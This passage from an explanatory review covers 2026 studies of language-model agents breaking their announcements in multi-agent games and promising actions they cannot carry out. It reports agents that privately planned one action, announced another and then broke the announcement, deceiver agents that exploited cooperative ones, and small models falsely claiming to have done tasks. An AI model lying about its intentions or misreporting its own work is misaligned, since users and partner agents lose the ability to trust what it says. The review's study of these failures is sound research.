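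Another model graded the explanations given with the broken announcements and found little or no sign in most of them that the agent was aware of contradicting the announcement. This is weak evidence about awareness because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, but it is also consistent with the models solving the game and giving little attention to an announcement they hadn't made.

### Announcements that agents chose themselves

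In July, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let agents write their own announcements. Five agents played the same six games for ten rounds, and each round had three stages:

1. Each agent wrote a private plan, with the action it intended and what it would tell the others.
2. The agents announced their actions one after another, and each saw the earlier announcements.
3. Each agent saw all the announcements and chose its actual action.

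After each round, the agents saw who had done what and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in single-model and mixed groups. This gave 126 conditions, each with 20 ten-round games. For the single-model groups, the next table gives the share of announcements that agents broke and, in brackets, the share of those that already contradicted the agent's private plan.

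| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public Goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | 15% (76%) | 0% (none to plan) | 25% (75%) |

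How often each model broke its announcements varied between games, so its record in one game would be a poor guide to its record in another. Claude never broke an announcement in Weakest Link, where everyone does best by working equally hard, but broke most of them in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Llama was the most reliable of the three models in the Tragedy of the Commons and the least reliable in the other five games.

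Across all 18 combinations, agents had privately planned about 79% of the breaks. In these cases they wrote down one action, announced another and then broke the announcement, so the objection about assigned announcements doesn't excuse most of the breaks. The clearest exception is GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where nearly all of its breaks came after an announcement that matched its plan. This makes sense because an agent in that game can safely hold back once it hears that someone else will volunteer.

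The instructions may have encouraged planned lies. Each agent had to state separately what it would do and what it would say, and the last stage was described as its "actual choice". An agent could easily take that as a hint that its message and its action may differ. A model's written reasoning, including these plans, also doesn't always reflect what drives its behaviour.

Some agents became more honest over time without behaving any better. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round and 6% in the second. They kept ordering the expensive dish but mostly stopped claiming they would order the cheap one.

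### Announcing the worse act and doing the better one

In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who eats it and adds 8 to the bill, while a cheap dish is worth 5 and adds 2. Ordering the expensive dish always leaves a diner 3.8 better off, because it is worth 5 more and raises each person's share of the bill by only 1.2. But if all five order it, each ends up with 2, compared with 3 if they all order the cheap dish.

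GPT-5.2 and Llama agents broke their announcements almost equally often in this game. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and earned 2.00 a round. Llama agents did the reverse and earned 2.99, close to the best possible result for the whole group.

The Llama agents gave one another an average trust score of only 1.07 out of 5, although they all benefited from what the others did. A listener who spotted the pattern could also have predicted almost every order by reversing what the agent said. A high rate of broken announcements therefore doesn't show that anyone was harmed or that the announcements were useless.

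### What happened in mixed groups

When Shi and colleagues had different models play together, some earned much more than others. In the Diner's Dilemma, one Llama agent that announced first earned 0.82 a round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62 each. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents played together, each earned 2.00.

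According to Shi and colleagues, the gaps arise because Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and responds by cooperating, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat it as cheap talk. This would be a serious problem in a marketplace, where a buyer's agent might set money aside on hearing "we have 40 chairs for you" from an agent that did not intend it as a commitment.

The gaps are real, but the payoffs fit this explanation poorly. The payoffs are what the rules would produce if the other four agents always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. The Claude agents misstated their orders in only 14% of cases, so they must have announced the expensive dish most of the time. The GPT-5.2 agents misstated theirs in 79% of cases, by announcing the cheap dish. If Llama had taken announcements at face value, it should have ordered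 the cheap dish more often with GPT-5.2 than with Claude, but it did so less often.

Llama may just have had a habit of ordering the cheap dish, as it did nearly every time in its own groups, right after every other agent had announced the expensive one. The gap also reversed when two Llama agents were grouped with three GPT-5.2 agents, where Llama earned 2.85 more. By the same arithmetic, the GPT-5.2 agents in that mix must have ordered the cheap dish in about 90% of rounds, although they never did so in groups of only GPT-5.2 agents.

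A gap in earnings doesn't always mean that one side exploited the other. In the El Farol Bar game, a single Claude agent that announced last earned 8.55 a round, while the four Llama agents playing with it earned almost nothing. The Llama agents mostly stayed home, which pays 0 whatever anyone else does, so Claude had the bar to itself without reducing their earnings.

### Promises that an agent cannot keep

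In all of these games, every agent could have done what it announced. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) studies agents that lack the ability to do what they announce. For example, a chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" may run only when the user writes to it, in which case its promise is empty whatever it meant.

Tang and colleagues give three reasons an agent may be unable to do what it announces. The agent may lack the tool it needs, such as email. It may not be running at the promised time. Or the promise may depend on someone the agent can't instruct, as in "a colleague will call you back". Anyone who knows how the agent is set up can check for these problems as soon as the agent makes the promise.

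One study gave agents 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder to pay the rent. Four small open-weight models, which had no tools and no information about when they would run again, promised something impossible in 37.2% of replies and falsely claimed to have done something in another 8.7%, a combined failure rate of 45.9%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4% of replies; it usually declined or told users how to get the result themselves. GPT-6.1 Sol also graded all the replies, including its own. Human checks suggested that it flagged too many failures, but the small models' failure rate would be at least 31.5% even if every doubtful case were excluded from the failures.

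Telling the small models when they would run and what they could remember reduced their failures to 25.0%. The same information made no difference when a scheduling tool was available. Some agents also promised a reminder without calling the tool to set it, which happened in 7.6% of the promises that needed the tool. For agents without tools, checking each reply and having the model rewrite the bad ones was the most effective remedy, cutting failures by 42.5 percentage points.

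These promises were to users, but a supplier's agent could just as easily tell a buyer's agent "I'll confirm the delivery slot tomorrow morning" even though it runs only when it receives a message. The buyer's agent couldn't detect the problem over A2A, which hides the other agent's tools, but the supplier could detect it and stop the message before it was sent.

### When an intended action misfires

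An agent may also choose the action it promised but end up taking a different one by accident. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) built such accidents into a repeated prisoner's dilemma in November. Two agents chose whether to cooperate or defect for 30 rounds, and the software reversed each choice with 10% probability. The researchers recorded both the choice and the resulting action, so they could tell a broken promise from an accident, but the other player saw only the action.

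All the agents ran on one small model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, with different instructions. Agents given neutral instructions lied in 1.1% of the relevant rounds, and agents told to be benevolent never did. Agents told to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. These results mostly show that the model followed its instructions, and are weak evidence of what it would do without them.

The experiment is more useful for showing what a partner can infer from a broken promise. Suppose a player thinks the other has a 10% chance of being a deceiver. An honest agent accidentally breaks its promise to cooperate 10% of the time. A deceiver that intends to defect 83% of the time breaks its promise about 76% of the time once accidents are included. One broken promise then raises the player's estimate that the other is a deceiver from 10% to about 46%, and a second in a row raises it to 87%.

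Messages helped honest agents recover from accidents. After both players had defected, neutral agents returned to cooperation with a probability of 0.22 when they could send messages and 0.09 when they couldn't. But messages also helped deceivers. In a four-player game about maintaining a shared resource, a single deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 7.13 a round with messages and 3.76 without. It could promise to do its share of the cleaning and then harvest, and the others couldn't exclude it.

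### Four explanations for a broken announcement

| Explanation | What happened | What a study has to record | Where this was possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | The agent never planned to do what it announced | The plan before the announcement | Shi and colleagues, July; Tirapongprasert and colleagues |
| Changing one's mind | The plan matched the announcement and changed afterwards | The plan before the announcement and the decision after it | Shi and colleagues, July |
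| Incapacity | The agent couldn't carry out the action, or the action misfired | The agent's tools, or its choice as well as the result | Tang and colleagues; Tirapongprasert and colleagues |
| Misreading | The listener took the announcement to mean more than the speaker did | What the listener expected | None of these studies directly |

The April study can't separate these explanations, because its agents had no plan when the announcement was made for them. Cicero stored the plan behind its messages, so researchers could use its records to tell lies from later changes of plan for individual moves, but not for looser promises such as alliances.

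Researchers would need a different experiment to test for misreading. They could ask each agent, just before its final choice, what it expects every other agent to do. They could also tell half of the groups that announcements are binding and see whether behaviour changes. Shi and colleagues suggest testing explicit instructions of this kind.

The explanations call for different remedies. A deposit may deter lying, and a scheduling tool would help an agent that can't run tomorrow, but neither would solve the other problem. A duty to report changes of plan would help when an agent changes its mind, and a shared definition of "announce" would help with misreading.

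### Newer models and real work

Several of the models in the two studies by Shi and colleagues already have successors. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied a related question with four newer models (GPT-5.5, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). They told pairs of agents how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had supposedly ended, let each agent apologise, and then asked both for their next move.

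Gemini cooperated 99% of the time after apologising for its own defection, compared with 96% for GPT-5.5, 73% for Claude and 48% for Mistral. After both sides had defected, Mistral cooperated less often when it apologised (49%) than when it didn't (94%). An apology doesn't announce a particular action, and these agents were apologising for moves the researchers had assigned. But the results suggest that words and actions remain loosely connected in some newer models, and that the connection still varies a great deal between models.

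It is uncertain how far these results apply to agents at work. In the games, agents know every payoff, choose from a short list of actions and are told to maximise their own result. They face no contracts, refund claims or lawsuits. The researchers also chose games in which an agent's own interest often conflicts with the group's, whereas a buying agent benefits from giving its correct delivery address. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems.

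The games are more informative about how behaviour varies. The same model went from perfect honesty to breaking most of its announcements when only the payoffs changed, so a model's good record in one task is weak evidence of how it will behave in another. Real purchasing agents also often have instructions to get the best deal for their firm, which is fairly close to maximising a payout.

Agents can break promises even when they gain nothing by it. Broken promises accounted for about a third of the failures that Khatua and colleagues examined in their coding experiment. That task was much closer to ordinary work than a game about a restaurant bill, but the researchers didn't record the agents' private plans, so they couldn't tell how many had lied, forgotten the promise or changed their plans. A firm could collect that evidence about its own purchasing agent by logging the plan, the message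 and the resulting order for each purchase.
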